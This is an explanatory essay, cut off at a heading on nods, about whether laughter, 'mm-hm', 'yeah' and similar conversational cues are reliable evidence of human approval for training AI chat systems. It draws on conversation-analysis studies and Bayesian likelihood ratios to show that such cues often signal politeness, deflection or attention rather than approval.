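# What laughter and other conversational cues reveal about human approval

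## What would it take for a laugh or an "mm-hm" to count as evidence of approval?

Conversational cues are the small reactions people give one another as they talk, such as a laugh, an "mm-hm", a nod or a follow-up question. Sociologists and linguists have studied them for decades. Developers of AI chat systems took an interest more recently because their systems learn from people's judgements of their answers. Those judgements are expensive to collect, and a laugh looks like a free one. Whether a laugh is such a judgement depends on how closely it tracks approval, meaning a person's favourable judgement of what was said to them.

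### Training on human judgements

A chat system starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers then train it on people's opinions of its answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score any answer. In the usual formula, called Bradley-Terry, the chance that a person picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. The chance is even when the scores are equal and approaches certainty as A's lead grows. The chat system then writes new answers, the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A shortcut called direct preference optimisation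 skips the reward model and trains the chat system directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Ordinary users give very little of it. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to give any at 1–3%, a loose estimate taken from a secondary source, and adds that those who do respond often hold extreme opinions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI chatbot receive a heart. The paper calls the heart an implicit signal, but it is explicit by the definition above, because a user who holds down a message and picks a heart means to give a verdict. Hearts cluster in a few kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and emotional bonding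 with the chatbot, and users often send one as a warm way to say goodbye.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) notes that asking users directly for feedback can disrupt a conversation, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that frequent requests make users less satisfied. Paid annotators can provide the missing feedback, but they follow guidelines that a company wrote, and Han and colleagues argue that their verdicts may not reflect what everyday users care about.

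Developers therefore turn to implicit feedback, a judgement inferred from behaviour that had another purpose. Search companies have long relied on it. A person clicks a link to read the page, and engineers count the click in the link's favour. Chat systems offer few links to click, so developers look at whether the user copies the answer, rephrases the question or complains. Some have rewarded chatbots when users laughed.

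How much such traces reveal varies. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 online workers as they read chatbot answers. Reward models that had only the text correctly guessed which of two answers a worker preferred about 55% of the time, little better than chance. A model that also had the traces reached 64%. The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements from the whole dataset before testing on parts of it. Words in a follow-up message can be more useful. Liu and colleagues had mixed results when they used users' follow-up comments to improve a model, but Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that a small model fixed 26% of the problems raised by real users when it revised its answers unaided, and 53% when it could read the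 user's comment. An AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and on these real conversations it agreed only weakly with human checkers. Such a complaint often states what went wrong. A laugh has no such content, so its value as evidence depends entirely on when people laugh and when they don't.

Silence is harder still to interpret. In 88,920 ChatGPT conversations described by Wang and colleagues, an automatic classifier found satisfaction in about 5% and dissatisfaction in about 12%. More than four in five showed neither. Those conversations shouldn't be counted as failures because, as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes, a user may be satisfied with an answer and not copy it. Reactions also depend on the kind of answer. Users are more likely to copy a block of code than words of comfort, even when the comfort was welcome.

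### Approval and its neighbours

Several other states produce the same cues as approval. In an invented example, Rosa tells her flatmate Ben that her old landlord is keeping her deposit. Ben advises her to stop paying rent on the new flat until she gets the deposit back, and to tell the new landlord that the dog ate her bank card. As he talks, Rosa says "mm-hm" twice, laughs at the part about the dog, and says "yeah, they're all crooks". She thanks him at the end. But she thinks the plan is terrible, and afterwards she looks up the number of a tenants' advice line.

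Rosa's "mm-hm" was genuine evidence that she was paying attention. She enjoyed the line about the dog, agreed with Ben about landlords, and said thanks to be polite. She did not approve of the advice, but someone who tallied her reactions would have counted five points in its favour. Conversely, a person may approve of an answer that corrects them, even though they disagreed with it at first and enjoyed none of it.

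### What conversation analysts look for

Conversation analysis is the study of recorded talk, turn by turn, to find what each contribution does for the people present. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed it within sociology in the 1960s (Goodwin and Heritage, *Conversation Analysis*, 1990). Analysts use audio and video of unstaged conversations. According to Hoey and Raymond, in *Managing Conversation Analysis Data*, they prefer recordings because interviews, field notes and experiments don't preserve the detail of what people did. Transcripts keep much of this detail, including overlapping speech, audible breaths, stretched vowels, silences timed to a tenth of a second, and laughter spelled out as it sounded.

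To decide what a speaker was doing with a remark, an analyst first looks at how the next speaker treated it. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, explain that someone who answers a question shows the questioner that they heard it as a question, and that the analyst can use the same display as evidence. In an example from Van Burgsteden (2023), *Next-turn proof procedure*, one speaker says it is a beautiful day, "isn't it?", and the other replies "Yeh it's just gorgeous". The "yeh" confirms the remark and "gorgeous" adds the second speaker's own opinion, so the second speaker took the remark as both a request for confirmation and an invitation to give a view.

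Van Burgsteden points out that "proof" is too strong a word for this test, since people can dodge. In one courtroom transcript, a lawyer suggests to a witness that she knew the defendant was interested in her, and she replies only that he had asked how she'd been. The test shows how a person publicly treated a remark, and inferring their private opinion takes a further step. Sacks and colleagues also give a reason not to read much into close listening. Anyone who may want to speak next has to follow the current turn to find out when it ends and whether the speaker has chosen somebody else to go next, so they have a motive to listen regardless of interest or politeness.

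People in conversation also have a public image to protect, which the sociologist Erving Goffman called face in an essay reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (1982). His definition, quoted in *The use of face work and politeness theory* (Spiers, 1998), begins with the "positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in an encounter. Other people can damage face, for instance by turning down an invitation or not laughing at a joke. Much of the softening in everyday talk prevents that damage.

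*Stance, Alignment, and Affiliation During Storytelling* (Stivers, 2008), a study of about 40 videotaped stories told by American English speakers, uses two further terms to separate kinds of support a listener can give. A listener shows structural alignment by letting the teller keep the floor until the story is over. (This is unrelated to "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.) Affiliation means siding with the teller's attitude to the events, finding them as funny or as sad as the teller does. In one family recording, a mother describes a basketball game that the Lakers had almost lost, and her son says "Yup" from behind her while he pours a glass of milk. He helps the story along without taking a position on the Lakers. A listener can also affiliate without aligning. A woman named Hyla is explaining the plot of a play when her friend Nancy breaks in too early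 to say how good it sounds, and Hyla tells her to wait.

"Preference" needs the most care of these words because AI developers and conversation analysts use it differently. In AI training, a preference is a person's choice of one answer over another, which developers take as a sign of what the person likes. In conversation analysis, preference organisation is the pattern by which people give some responses promptly and plainly and others late and with padding. Pillet-Shore (2017) states explicitly in *Preference Organization* that the pattern concerns public conduct, not private desires. Most of the field agrees, but Pillet-Shore (2023) notes in *Preference* that Bilmes holds a minority view, which ties the pattern to the conventional ways of expressing personal wishes.

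In an example from her 2017 article, Bella invites Ann over for coffee that morning. Ann takes a breath, gives a small laugh, says "Well that's awfully sweet of yuh", says she doesn't think she can make it, and explains that she has an advertisement in the paper and must stay near the phone. This is a typical "dispreferred" response, in which Ann delays, softens and excuses her refusal. An acceptance would have been the "preferred" response even if Ann dreaded the visit. A program that scored only the opening of her reply would record a laugh and a compliment but miss the refusal.

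### The likelihood ratio

A cue counts as evidence of approval if it occurs more often when people approve than when they don't. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The prior odds are the odds of approval before anyone reacted, and the posterior odds are the odds of approval afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the rate of the cue among approved replies divided by its rate among disapproved ones.

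Suppose, with invented numbers, that people approve of 60% of a chatbot's replies, and that they laugh at 20% of the replies they approve of and 15% of the rest. Of 1,000 replies, they approve of 600 and laugh at 120 of those, and they laugh at 60 of the other 400. So 120 of the 180 laughs, or 67%, go to approved replies. Multiplying the prior odds of 1.5 (60 to 40) by the likelihood ratio of about 1.33 (20 to 15) gives the same result, odds of 2 to 1. A laugh therefore raises the estimated chance of approval from 60% to 67%, and the absence of a laugh lowers it only to 59%.

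The table keeps the starting point of 60% and changes only the rates.

| Cue | Rate when the person approves | Rate when they don't | Likelihood ratio | Chance of approval after the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laugh, slightly favouring approval | 20% | 15% | 1.33 | 67% |
| Laugh, equally common either way | 20% | 20% | 1 | 60% |
| Laugh, more common with disapproval | 15% | 20% | 0.75 | 53% |
| A rare, deliberate heart | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | 97% |

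When the ratio is below 1, the laugh is evidence against approval, and a developer who rewarded it would train the system in the wrong direction. The heart shows that explicit feedback can be strong evidence even when it is scarce. A cue that turns up in every conversation can still be nearly worthless as evidence of approval.

Ann and Rosa show why the ratio for laughter could be low. Pressure to protect the other person's face makes people laugh at things they don't approve of, which raises the second rate and moves the ratio towards 1. If people laugh particularly when they are about to refuse or are describing their own troubles, the ratio could fall below 1. Transcripts can show that such laughs exist, but to estimate the two rates, a researcher also needs a separate measure of approval, such as a private rating afterwards, for all replies, whether or not they drew a laugh.

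Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a formal version of the idea that behaviour carries information about what people want. They wrote it with robots in mind. A person who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. In general the person picks an option *c* from a set of options, with a probability that grows with its reward:

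P(*c*) = exp(β × reward of *c*) / the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, every option is equally likely whatever the person wants, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the choice provides no evidence of what they want. With a higher β, each choice shifts the estimate further, by the same Bayesian rule as in the laugh example.

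Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who guesses wrongly which options a person had may draw worse conclusions about the reward. Ann had decided not to go, so her real options were a blunt refusal and a gentle one, and her laugh was part of the gentle one. A developer who supposed that she could either laugh or stay silent might mistake the laugh for approval. The formula also assumes that people choose their reactions to serve the same reward that the machine is trying to learn. Ann's laugh served her friendship with Bella, however she felt about the coffee.

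## Why do people laugh when nothing is funny?

In the 1980s Robert Provine, a neuroscientist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, brought people into his laboratory to watch *Saturday Night Live*, an American comedy programme. They barely laughed, so he went out and listened to people talking in public. According to Mental Floss, he stood near places such as the queue for a dormitory cafeteria and wrote down what he heard. He collected more than 1,200 laughs, and nearly 90% of them came after ordinary remarks such as "I see your point". Edge's *SCIENCE TIMES FINDINGS* (2007) puts the share at 80 to 90%. Even the jokes that drew laughs were mild, such as "You smell like you had a good workout."

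Despite this figure, a laugh could still be good evidence of a funny remark. Jokes are rare, so they could account for a small share of all laughs and still draw laughter far more reliably than other remarks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of every 10,000 remarks are jokes, and that people laugh after half of the jokes and 6% of the other remarks. They then laugh at 100 jokes and 588 other remarks. About 15% of the laughs follow a joke, in line with Provine's count, yet a laugh is about eight times as likely after a joke as after another remark. Provine's count can't supply these rates because it leaves out the remarks that nobody laughed at.

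His count does establish that people laugh a great deal when nobody has made a joke. Conversation analysts' recordings help to explain why.

### Inviting a laugh

Speakers often laugh during or just after their own words. Gail Jefferson argued in 1979 that such a laugh can invite the listener to laugh too. According to Holt's summary of her account in *Laughter and laughables in conversation* (2007), the listener accepts by joining in, often before the speaker has stopped.

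Samtalegrammatik's *Laughter as a means to downplay*, an entry in an online grammar of Danish conversation, includes an example from a phone call. B is ill and has asked C for a favour, so they need to meet. C asks whether B will be "down there" the next day, and B expects to be. C then says that she will probably stop by between twelve and seven, pausing for 1.8 seconds in the middle of the sentence and for 1.6 seconds just before "twelve". When she finishes, B says nothing for half a second. C laughs, B joins in and says "okay" through the laughter, and C asks when B will be leaving.

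C's hesitation is the first sign of trouble, since a seven-hour window is too long to be much use as an appointment. B's silence is the second, because a listener would normally have said "yes" or "mm" by then. C laughs as if her own offer were a little absurd, and B's laugh helps them move on. C evidently doesn't consider the plan settled, because she immediately asks about times, though someone who heard only the laughter might think B liked it.

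A listener can also decline an invitation to laugh. In one of Jefferson's examples, Bee laughs as she tells Ava that she spent an hour and fifteen minutes of a class watching a man's hands. Instead of laughing, Ava asks what's the matter with him. Bee starts to explain, which gives Ava more of the story than a laugh might have.

*The last laugh* (Holt, 2010) suggests why listeners sometimes decline to laugh along. In a large collection of recordings, Holt found that people often drop a topic after laughing about it together. Listeners who wanted to keep a topic going would start talking about it while the speaker was still laughing, instead of joining in. So a listener may hold back a laugh out of interest in the topic, while a shared laugh may mean that both people are ready to leave it.

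In an exchange printed in *Notes on laughter in the pursuit of intimacy*, by Jefferson, Sacks and Schegloff, Al asks Bev what she wants to talk about. They start to laugh at almost the same instant, laugh in step, and finish together, each with an audible breath in. Bev immediately asks how his day was. The end of a shared laugh can give people a clear place to start a new topic, even if they weren't ending an earlier one.

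In a preliminary look at three large collections of phone calls, Holt (2007) found that one person laughing alone was far more common than both laughing together. Silence after someone's laugh is therefore ordinary and doesn't show that the remark fell flat.

### Laughing about one's own troubles

People laugh as they describe their own misfortunes, and a sympathetic listener may do best not to join in. Samtalegrammatik gives an excerpt from *Natteravnen* ("Night Owl"), a Danish radio programme whose listeners phone in with their problems. Lisbeth tells the host, Lars, about her treatment for anxiety. When he asks whether it helped, she says it did, but "the money ran out", and she laughs. Lars says "yes" while she is still laughing, but doesn't laugh himself. Lisbeth then says, without laughing, that she was back to square one.

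Lisbeth answers the question with the good news first, and laughs when she gets to the bad news. By laughing, she makes light of her loss, which Jefferson calls being "troubles-resistant", and lets Lars know that he needn't be alarmed. Lars replies with a plain "yes", which is "troubles-receptive" in Jefferson's terms because he shows that he will hear about the trouble. His reply leaves Lisbeth room to continue, and she tells him how serious the setback was. Someone who used laughs to find the high point of this conversation would wrongly pick the moment when Lisbeth says she lost her treatment.

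*On the organization of laughter in talk about troubles* (Jefferson, 1984) examines when a listener may suitably laugh while someone describes their troubles. A laugh in the wrong place can be the first step towards withholding sympathy. *Using Laugh Responses to Defuse Complaints* (Holt, 2012) retells one of Jefferson's cases, in which a woman laughs as she describes how her cat climbed up and tapped her on the shoulder. The other woman, who has been talking about her poor health, says how much her household misses a cat she gave away and that she is sick she ever got rid of him. The first woman laughs for three beats, pauses for a fifth of a second, and says "You could have kept him", the least sympathetic remark in the exchange.

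Speakers may also laugh when they admit to something that could count against them. McKenzie's *Vicissitudes of laughter* looks at interviews with aid workers in Israel and the Palestinian Territories. Their profession is supposed to rest on self-sacrifice, so workers who say they find the job satisfying risk looking like opportunists who benefit from a war. McKenzie examines how they use laughter to handle that risk and stay on good terms with the interviewer.

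### Discouraging a complaint

Someone listening to a complaint about a third person may not want to join in the criticism, or to let down the person complaining by disagreeing. In her study of English phone calls, Holt found a few listeners who laughed instead, although nothing in the complaint was funny. The three cases she analyses all come from calls between a woman named Lesley and her mother, and they follow the same four steps.

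| Step | A lift home from church | A relative's presents | A memorial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Lesley says that her mother's friend is imposing on the people who drive her home | Lesley says that her sister-in-law sends the children very little money | The mother asks how Lesley's mother-in-law dares expect to be at the service |
| Lukewarm reply | The mother says that the drivers don't seem to mind | The mother says that things are so expensive these days | Lesley says "I know, yes" in a smiling voice |
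| Stronger complaint | Lesley points out that they don't drive her mother home | Lesley says that they get "nasty remarks" when they can't afford Christmas presents | The mother says that the woman was "so wicked" to Louisa, who has died |
| Laugh | The mother, three high beats | The mother, two high beats | Lesley, three breathy beats after a pause |

Lesley could support a complaint much more willingly. When a fellow teacher named Robbie criticised a colleague, Lesley immediately said "That's right" and added that the woman was "just ticking over". A two-beat laugh offers much less support. Each listener who laughed had already tried a lukewarm reply, and the complaint had only grown stronger, so Holt describes the laugh as a second attempt to discourage it.

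Her interpretation rests largely on what the speakers did after laughing. After laughing about the Christmas presents, the mother said "dear dear dear" and "never mind", then began talking about babysitting the night before. After laughing about the lift home, she answered Lesley's point briefly and moved on to a man who used to drive her and had since been in hospital. Lesley had more trouble moving on from the memorial service. She laughed, said "yes", and tried to end the call with "okay love", but her mother talked over her with more about how much Louisa had done for the woman. Lesley answered with short agreements until her mother ended the subject herself and added that one mustn't grumble. Jefferson, who transcribed the call, remarked in a footnote that Lesley seemed to be doing "friendly censorship".

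Holt had only six such cases, which she noticed in a much larger collection of laughter. They are enough to show that people can use a laugh in this way, and even one clear case would refute a rule that a laugh always signals approval, but six cases can't establish how common the practice is. Holt picked them because they had both the complaint and the laugh. To estimate a rate, she would have needed every complaint in the recordings, including those that drew agreement, silence or an argument. Many analysts in this tradition don't want such a rate. McKenzie explains that they set aside how typical a practice is and study how the people present make sense of it. That suits their purpose, but a developer still has neither of the two rates needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

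### Disagreement and ridicule

Laughter can also help people get through an argument they haven't resolved. *Why we laugh when nothing's funny*, an analysis of eight conversation excerpts, introduces the term "coping laughter" for laughter meant to repair, recast or draw attention away from something unwelcome in the conversation. The paper distinguishes two types by who starts laughing.

Suppose that Rosa and Ben, the invented flatmates from the earlier conversation about a withheld deposit, are talking again, and Rosa finally tells Ben that his plan would get her evicted. Ben laughs and says that at least she'd be rid of the landlord. Rosa laughs too, and Ben asks what she wants for dinner. Ben's laugh covers his embarrassment at having his advice rejected and turns a serious exchange into a joke. Rosa's laugh softens the rejection, and laughing together lets them change the subject. They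 have dealt with the awkwardness, but neither has changed their mind about the plan.

People who are teased often laugh but also deny what the tease implies. In a study summarised by Holt, Paul Drew found laughter in the responses to about a third of the teases he collected. Some people laughed and added a joke of their own. Others laughed and then seriously denied what the teaser had implied, and some denied it first and laughed only when the other people present did. In the last two groups, the same person laughed and denied the tease within seconds, so counting only the laughs would miss the denials.

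Few people can laugh on command. When Provine asked people to do it, they grew annoyed and told him they couldn't, according to Deseret News. He took this as a sign that laughter is spontaneous and hard to fake. But spontaneous laughter can have regular effects. Lesley's mother may not have decided to laugh at the complaint about Christmas presents, but her laugh would still have helped to close the subject.

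In all these cases the laugher is trying to keep the peace. People also laugh to mock, and the communication scholar Phillip Glenn distinguishes "laughing with" someone from "laughing at" them. In *Don't make me laugh*, Clift (2016) studied the second kind in recordings of families and broadcast interviews. At an American dinner table in the early 1970s, fourteen-year-old Virginia waits until her mother has left the room and begs her brother Wesley to help her get a bigger allowance. She says "please" twice and adds that she'd do it for him. Wesley looks at her for four-tenths of a second and bursts out laughing, and his girlfriend Prudence joins in. Virginia doesn't laugh, and says "please" again. Wesley tells her he'll think about it, then laughs again when she slumps in her chair.

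Virginia's request called for a yes or a no, and she had said nothing meant to be funny. The pause before Wesley's laugh already suggested a refusal. Virginia repeated "please" as though he hadn't laughed. Prudence was laughing both with Wesley and at Virginia.

Clift found the same double effect in a British family. Emily, who is nineteen and has recently been in trouble for skipping work, hears that the coming Saturday is her mother's fortieth birthday. She replies only "Working". Her mother, Jane, then asks Emily's father, Simon, what is happening on Sunday, and Emily answers for him that she's working then too. Simon throws up his arms and bellows with laughter while Jane lets her hand drop to the table. He stops abruptly, turns back to his computer, and soon tells Emily that she is "a case". His laugh took Jane's side against Emily, yet Emily's refusal to attend the birthday would rank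 high on a list of remarks ordered by the volume of laughter that followed.

### Laughter as real warmth

Clift and Holt chose unusual moments, so their examples don't show that laughter is mostly resistance or scorn. In their chapter on intimacy, Jefferson and colleagues describe laughter that brings people closer. They studied what happens when someone says something rude or obscene. People tend to talk this way with those they know well, so a speaker who does it may be proposing that the conversation is, or could become, an intimate one. The listener then has to accept the proposal, reject it or avoid doing either.

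They arranged the responses on a scale from cold to warm. At the cold end, Rick distances himself from Jo's use of the word "orgasmic" by replying that Jo said it. Saying nothing is slightly warmer. When Ken compares a jacket to diarrhoea, nobody responds. He laughs and insists that he isn't joking, but there is another silence before Louise remarks on the time. Ignoring the offensive part and responding to the rest is warmer still. When Emma uses a racist comparison to describe her bathtub, Lottie passes over it and checks only that the tub is black.

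Laughter comes fourth, as a way of appreciating the remark. Two responses are even warmer. A listener can answer in kind, as Arlene does when Daniel says he threw up on the way home and she replies with a line about vomiting in a new car. Or the listener can go further than the speaker. At a 1963 training session for prison guards, one man told a story about a drunken shipmate rolling in his own vomit, and another followed it with something more disgusting.

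On this scale, a laugh is a sign of friendliness and ranks well above silence, but the people who fully accepted the invitation did so in words. Holt cites a related point from Glenn's *Laughter in Interaction* that a listener who laughs at a risky remark becomes slightly involved in it but can still hold back without saying so.

People also make an effort to keep a good laugh going. In another recording in the same chapter, Cal is telling a joke to Bart and Len. Each time the laughter begins to die down, Bart or Len says "oops", referring to the part they have just heard, and the laughter starts up again. At one point Cal says "so" and tries to continue, but Len says "oops" and Cal gives up and laughs with them. He returns to the joke only after they have extended the laughter three times. All three are clearly enjoying themselves, and a developer who counted their laughs as a sign of enjoyment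 would be right.

### What a count leaves out

A simple count would treat Lisbeth's, Wesley's and Cal's laughs alike, but an analyst can tell them apart because the recording preserves where each one came and what followed. Position is the simplest clue. According to *Laughter* (Holt and Glenn, 2015), most laughs come either at the end of the laugher's own turn or in response to what someone else has just said. Lisbeth laughed about her own bad luck at the end of her turn, while Wesley laughed in response to his sister's request. To learn what a listener thought of a remark, an analyst first has to set aside the speaker's own laughter.

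A laugh may not be about the remark nearest to it. *Laughter at Last* (Holt, 2016) describes speakers who say something playful, often a question in exaggerated language, and don't laugh until the other person is replying or has replied. The laugh is about their own playful remark, so a program that attributed every laugh to the last thing said would wrongly attribute it to the reply.

Timing helps too. Al and Bev began laughing together, whereas Wesley laughed after a noticeable gap and Lesley after six-tenths of a second. A late laugh isn't always unfriendly, but a listener who delays has usually passed up an earlier chance to agree. In *Sometimes a frog in your throat is just a frog in your throat*, Jefferson (2010) recalls that in her first transcripts, as a part-time typist in 1963, she wrote only "(laugh)" wherever someone laughed. Two years later she took a class with Harvey Sacks,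 who spelled laughter out as "heh" and "ha", and from then on she tried to capture each syllable and where it fell among the words.

What the partner does next is often the best evidence, and it can show that there was no laugh at all. Jefferson describes a hospital recording in which Tom, a trainee doctor, reports on a patient to Jill, a senior physician. His voice is breathy and rough, and Jill twice laughs slightly, apparently because she mistakes the noises for laughter. Tom tells her that he isn't laughing and has a frog in his throat. The next time he makes such a noise, he clears his throat at once, and Jill doesn't laugh.

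Jefferson suspected a similar mix-up in a telephone call between President Nixon and Henry Petersen, a Justice Department official, during the Watergate scandal. Petersen says he told a reporter there was nothing he could tell him, and his voice turns throaty on the last words. Nixon says "right" with a laugh in it, as if they shared some scorn for the reporter. Petersen then rephrases, explaining that he just can't say anything about the matter and doesn't want to confirm or deny it, and Nixon says "that's right" without a laugh. Jefferson presents this as speculation, but the sequence is suggestive because Nixon's response changed after Petersen rephrased, although the throaty sound was still there. Jill got it wrong twice even with the whole conversation to go on, and an automatic laughter detector would have only the sound.

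### Typed laughter

All of these recordings are of speech, but people mostly type to chatbots, so a developer will usually be looking at "haha", "lol" or a laughing emoji. Typing these is a different act from laughing, although they are tempting to count because a text search finds them easily. A person chooses to type "haha", can do so with a straight face, and can delete it before sending, so Provine's observation that people can't laugh on command doesn't apply.

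Much of the timing disappears as well. Two people can't synchronize as Al and Bev did, and a pause of forty seconds may only mean that someone was boarding a bus. A typed laugh still has a position in the conversation, so it could have similar uses. A person who writes "and then my funding ran out lol" could be making light of a problem, much as Lisbeth did. "Haha maybe" could soften a refusal, and a lone "haha" could be a polite way to let a subject drop. Researchers would need collections of real messages, not recorded phone calls, to learn whether and how often people use typed laughs in these ways. But the "lol" in a complaint such as "lol it deleted my whole essay" is plainly not praise for the software, and a text search would count it like any other laugh.

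## What does a listener commit to by saying "mm-hm" or "yeah"?

"Mm-hm", "yeah" and nods are easier to miss in a recording than laughs, and speech recognisers often drop the spoken ones, but listeners produce them constantly. In *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000) filmed students listening to a stranger's story and counted a small response about every three and a half seconds. Counting each response as approval of the speaker would give about 170 approvals in ten minutes of talk.

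### From "back channel" to "continuer"

In *On getting a word in edgewise*, the linguist Victor Yngve (1970) gave these responses their best-known name. He pointed out that both people in a conversation speak and listen at the same time. One has the turn, and the other sends short messages such as "yes" and "uh-huh" over what he called the back channel, without taking the turn. Other researchers chose names that already interpreted the responses, in very different ways. *Listener response*, an overview of the field, lists "signals of continued attention" from 1952, which implies only that the listener is following, and "assent terms" from 1968, which implies agreement.

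Emanuel Schegloff wrote of "assent terms" in 1968. By 1982, in *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement*, he thought that neither attention nor assent could explain responses like "uh huh" in general. A listener who says "uh huh" claims to be paying attention but doesn't prove it. Often the claim isn't needed, because the listener is already looking at the speaker. Almost any reply would also show attention to what came before, so attention can't explain why someone says "uh huh" rather than something else.

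Schegloff's own explanation is based on turn-taking. Somebody else may start talking whenever a speaker finishes a sentence or other complete unit, so a person can tell a long story only if the listeners keep declining to take over. A listener who says "uh huh" openly declines and shows that they expect the speaker to go on. Schegloff called "uh huh" a continuer when it is used this way.

A listener can do this and still miss the point. In one of his examples, a man phones a radio show about a woman who signed a contract for her son, a minor, in which the small print took away what the large print gave. The caller has heard of a judge who got sick of such contracts and declared one void. The host, who has been saying "mm hm" throughout, says it again. But the caller has finished. The "mm hm" shows him that the host is waiting for more and so hasn't understood, and he has to explain that the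 ruling could help the woman.

People nevertheless tend to hear "uh huh" as understanding and even agreement, and Schegloff explains why. A listener can question almost anything with "what?" or "who?", so one who doesn't seems to have understood. People also use such questions to lead up to a disagreement, as in "You paid how much?", so a listener who doesn't ask one seems to agree as well. Both inferences depend on the listener not having asked, and the listener may still ask a minute later. Some researchers who adopted Yngve's term counted requests for clarification as backchannels too. A tally made that way would combine "uh huh" and "what?", although a listener says one instead of the other.

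Sometimes a speaker wants more than a continuer. Another caller acts out how she hailed a taxi, waving her arm and crying "I wancha I wancha", and the host says only "mm hm". She breaks off to tell him that she is waving her arm right now in her living room, and laughs. This time he laughs too, and she resumes the story. Schegloff suggests that she wanted a livelier response the first time. He adds that a listener who gives the same response four or five times in a row may be hinting at fading interest, while varying the responses can hide it.

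### "Mm-hm", "yeah" and "wow"

According to the summary in *When Phonation Matters*, Jefferson's *Notes on a systematic deployment of the acknowledgement tokens* (1984) found that "mm hm" and "uh huh" mark "passive recipiency", meaning the listener is content to go on listening. "Yeah" marks "imminent speakership", meaning the listener is getting ready to talk. They may be about to agree, object or change the subject, and the "yeah" alone doesn't show which. Even specialists find "yeah" hard to classify. According to *Yeah but how*, studies of such words usually list their functions but rarely explain how the researchers decided which function a given example had.

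Listeners also say "wow", "oh God" or "beautiful" while somebody else is talking. Goodwin (1986), in *Between and within*, called these responses assessments and showed that speakers treat them differently from continuers. One of his examples comes from Hyla and Nancy, the friends who were discussing a play. Hyla mentions a girl of fifteen or sixteen whose mother won't let her wear nail polish or short skirts. Nancy says "uh huh" on the last syllable of "sixteen", and Hyla talks straight over it to get to the mother. When Nancy says "Oh wow" about the ban, Hyla has just remembered something else she wants to say, but she breathes in until Nancy has finished before she starts speaking.

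Goodwin found other ways in which speakers avoid moving on before an assessment is finished. In another exchange, Hyla has almost finished saying that she doesn't know how something will be when Nancy starts an "Oh wow". Hyla adds "for the play", which extends her sentence until Nancy is done. Goodwin explains why speakers wait for assessments but not for continuers by what each response is about. A continuer treats the last remark as leading to the next, so the speaker can go on at once. An assessment is about the particular thing just mentioned, and would no longer fit if the speaker had moved on.

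So Nancy's "Oh wow" is good evidence that she took in what Hyla said and found it remarkable. It is weaker evidence of approval, because she was reacting to a strict mother, not to Hyla's opinion or advice. People can also say "wow" to something they don't accept, such as a builder's estimate.

### What a distracted listener can still do

Bavelas and colleagues tested a similar distinction by experiment. They called "mhm", "yeah" and most nods generic responses, because these would suit almost any story. A specific response suits a particular moment in a particular story, as when the listener winces, looks frightened when a stranger orders the narrator into his car, or supplies a few words. When one narrator said that he had decided, like an idiot, to climb a cliff instead of doing something else, his listener put in "going up the road", and the narrator repeated the phrase in his own sentence.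 Two analysts who didn't know the researchers' predictions sorted the responses independently and agreed on 95%. The researchers left out smiles and laughs that came alone, because they couldn't reliably tell the merely polite ones from those that matched the narrator's amusement.

In the first experiment, 39 students each told a stranger about a close call, such as a skiing accident that almost happened. Most of the strangers listened normally or so that they could summarise or retell the story, but ten had to count the days until Christmas while the narrator talked. In the first minute, the attentive listeners averaged 13.3 generic and 3.8 specific responses, and the counters averaged 6.1 and 0.3. Raters who watched only the narrators scored their storytelling at 3.1 out of 5 when the listener was attentive and 2.2 when the listener was counting, though the plots were equally promising.

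However, the narrators had heard the instructions, so some may have seen no point in trying. In a second experiment, with 24 pairs, the narrators knew only that their partner would be listening for something. Half the listeners followed the story. The other half counted the words that began with "t" and pressed a hidden button for each one, so they looked at the narrator and listened intently without following what the words meant. Their generic responses fell only from 8.9 a minute to about 7, partly because a few of them gave a great many. Their specific responses fell from 2.2 a minute to 0.08.

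People who were following the story gave generic responses about 1.25 times as often as the word-counters, who weren't following it, and specific responses nearly 28 times as often, though the larger figure depends on very few responses by the word-counters. Neither ratio measures approval, but people can't approve of a story they haven't followed, and the word-counters still said "mhm" and nodded almost as often as everyone else. Bavelas and colleagues also warn against treating generic responses as a sign of inattention, since they are the most common responses among people who listen normally.

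The endings of the stories were affected most. One narrator, a skilful storyteller who had worked as a logger, described running from a falling tree until its tip clipped his foot "like a whip". His listener, who was counting "t" words, nodded slightly and smiled. The narrator began to falter. He said he didn't know how exciting that was, explained again why there had been no way out, and finished with "that's all!" The researchers checked whether endings were abrupt, rambling or choppy, or whether the narrator insisted on how dangerous the event had been. Endings averaged 2.25 out of a possible three faults when the listener was counting words, and 0.4 when the listener was listening normally.

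Bavelas and colleagues think the missing specific responses helped to cause this, but they couldn't separate cause from effect, because a dull story also draws fewer responses. Listeners may also influence a story's content. Tolins and Fox Tree (2014), in *Addressee backchannels steer narrative development*, found that storytellers tend to move on to a new event after a generic response and to expand on an earlier one after a specific response. These reactions are therefore awkward to use as a score, because the listener may be helping to shape the story being scored.

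### Nods

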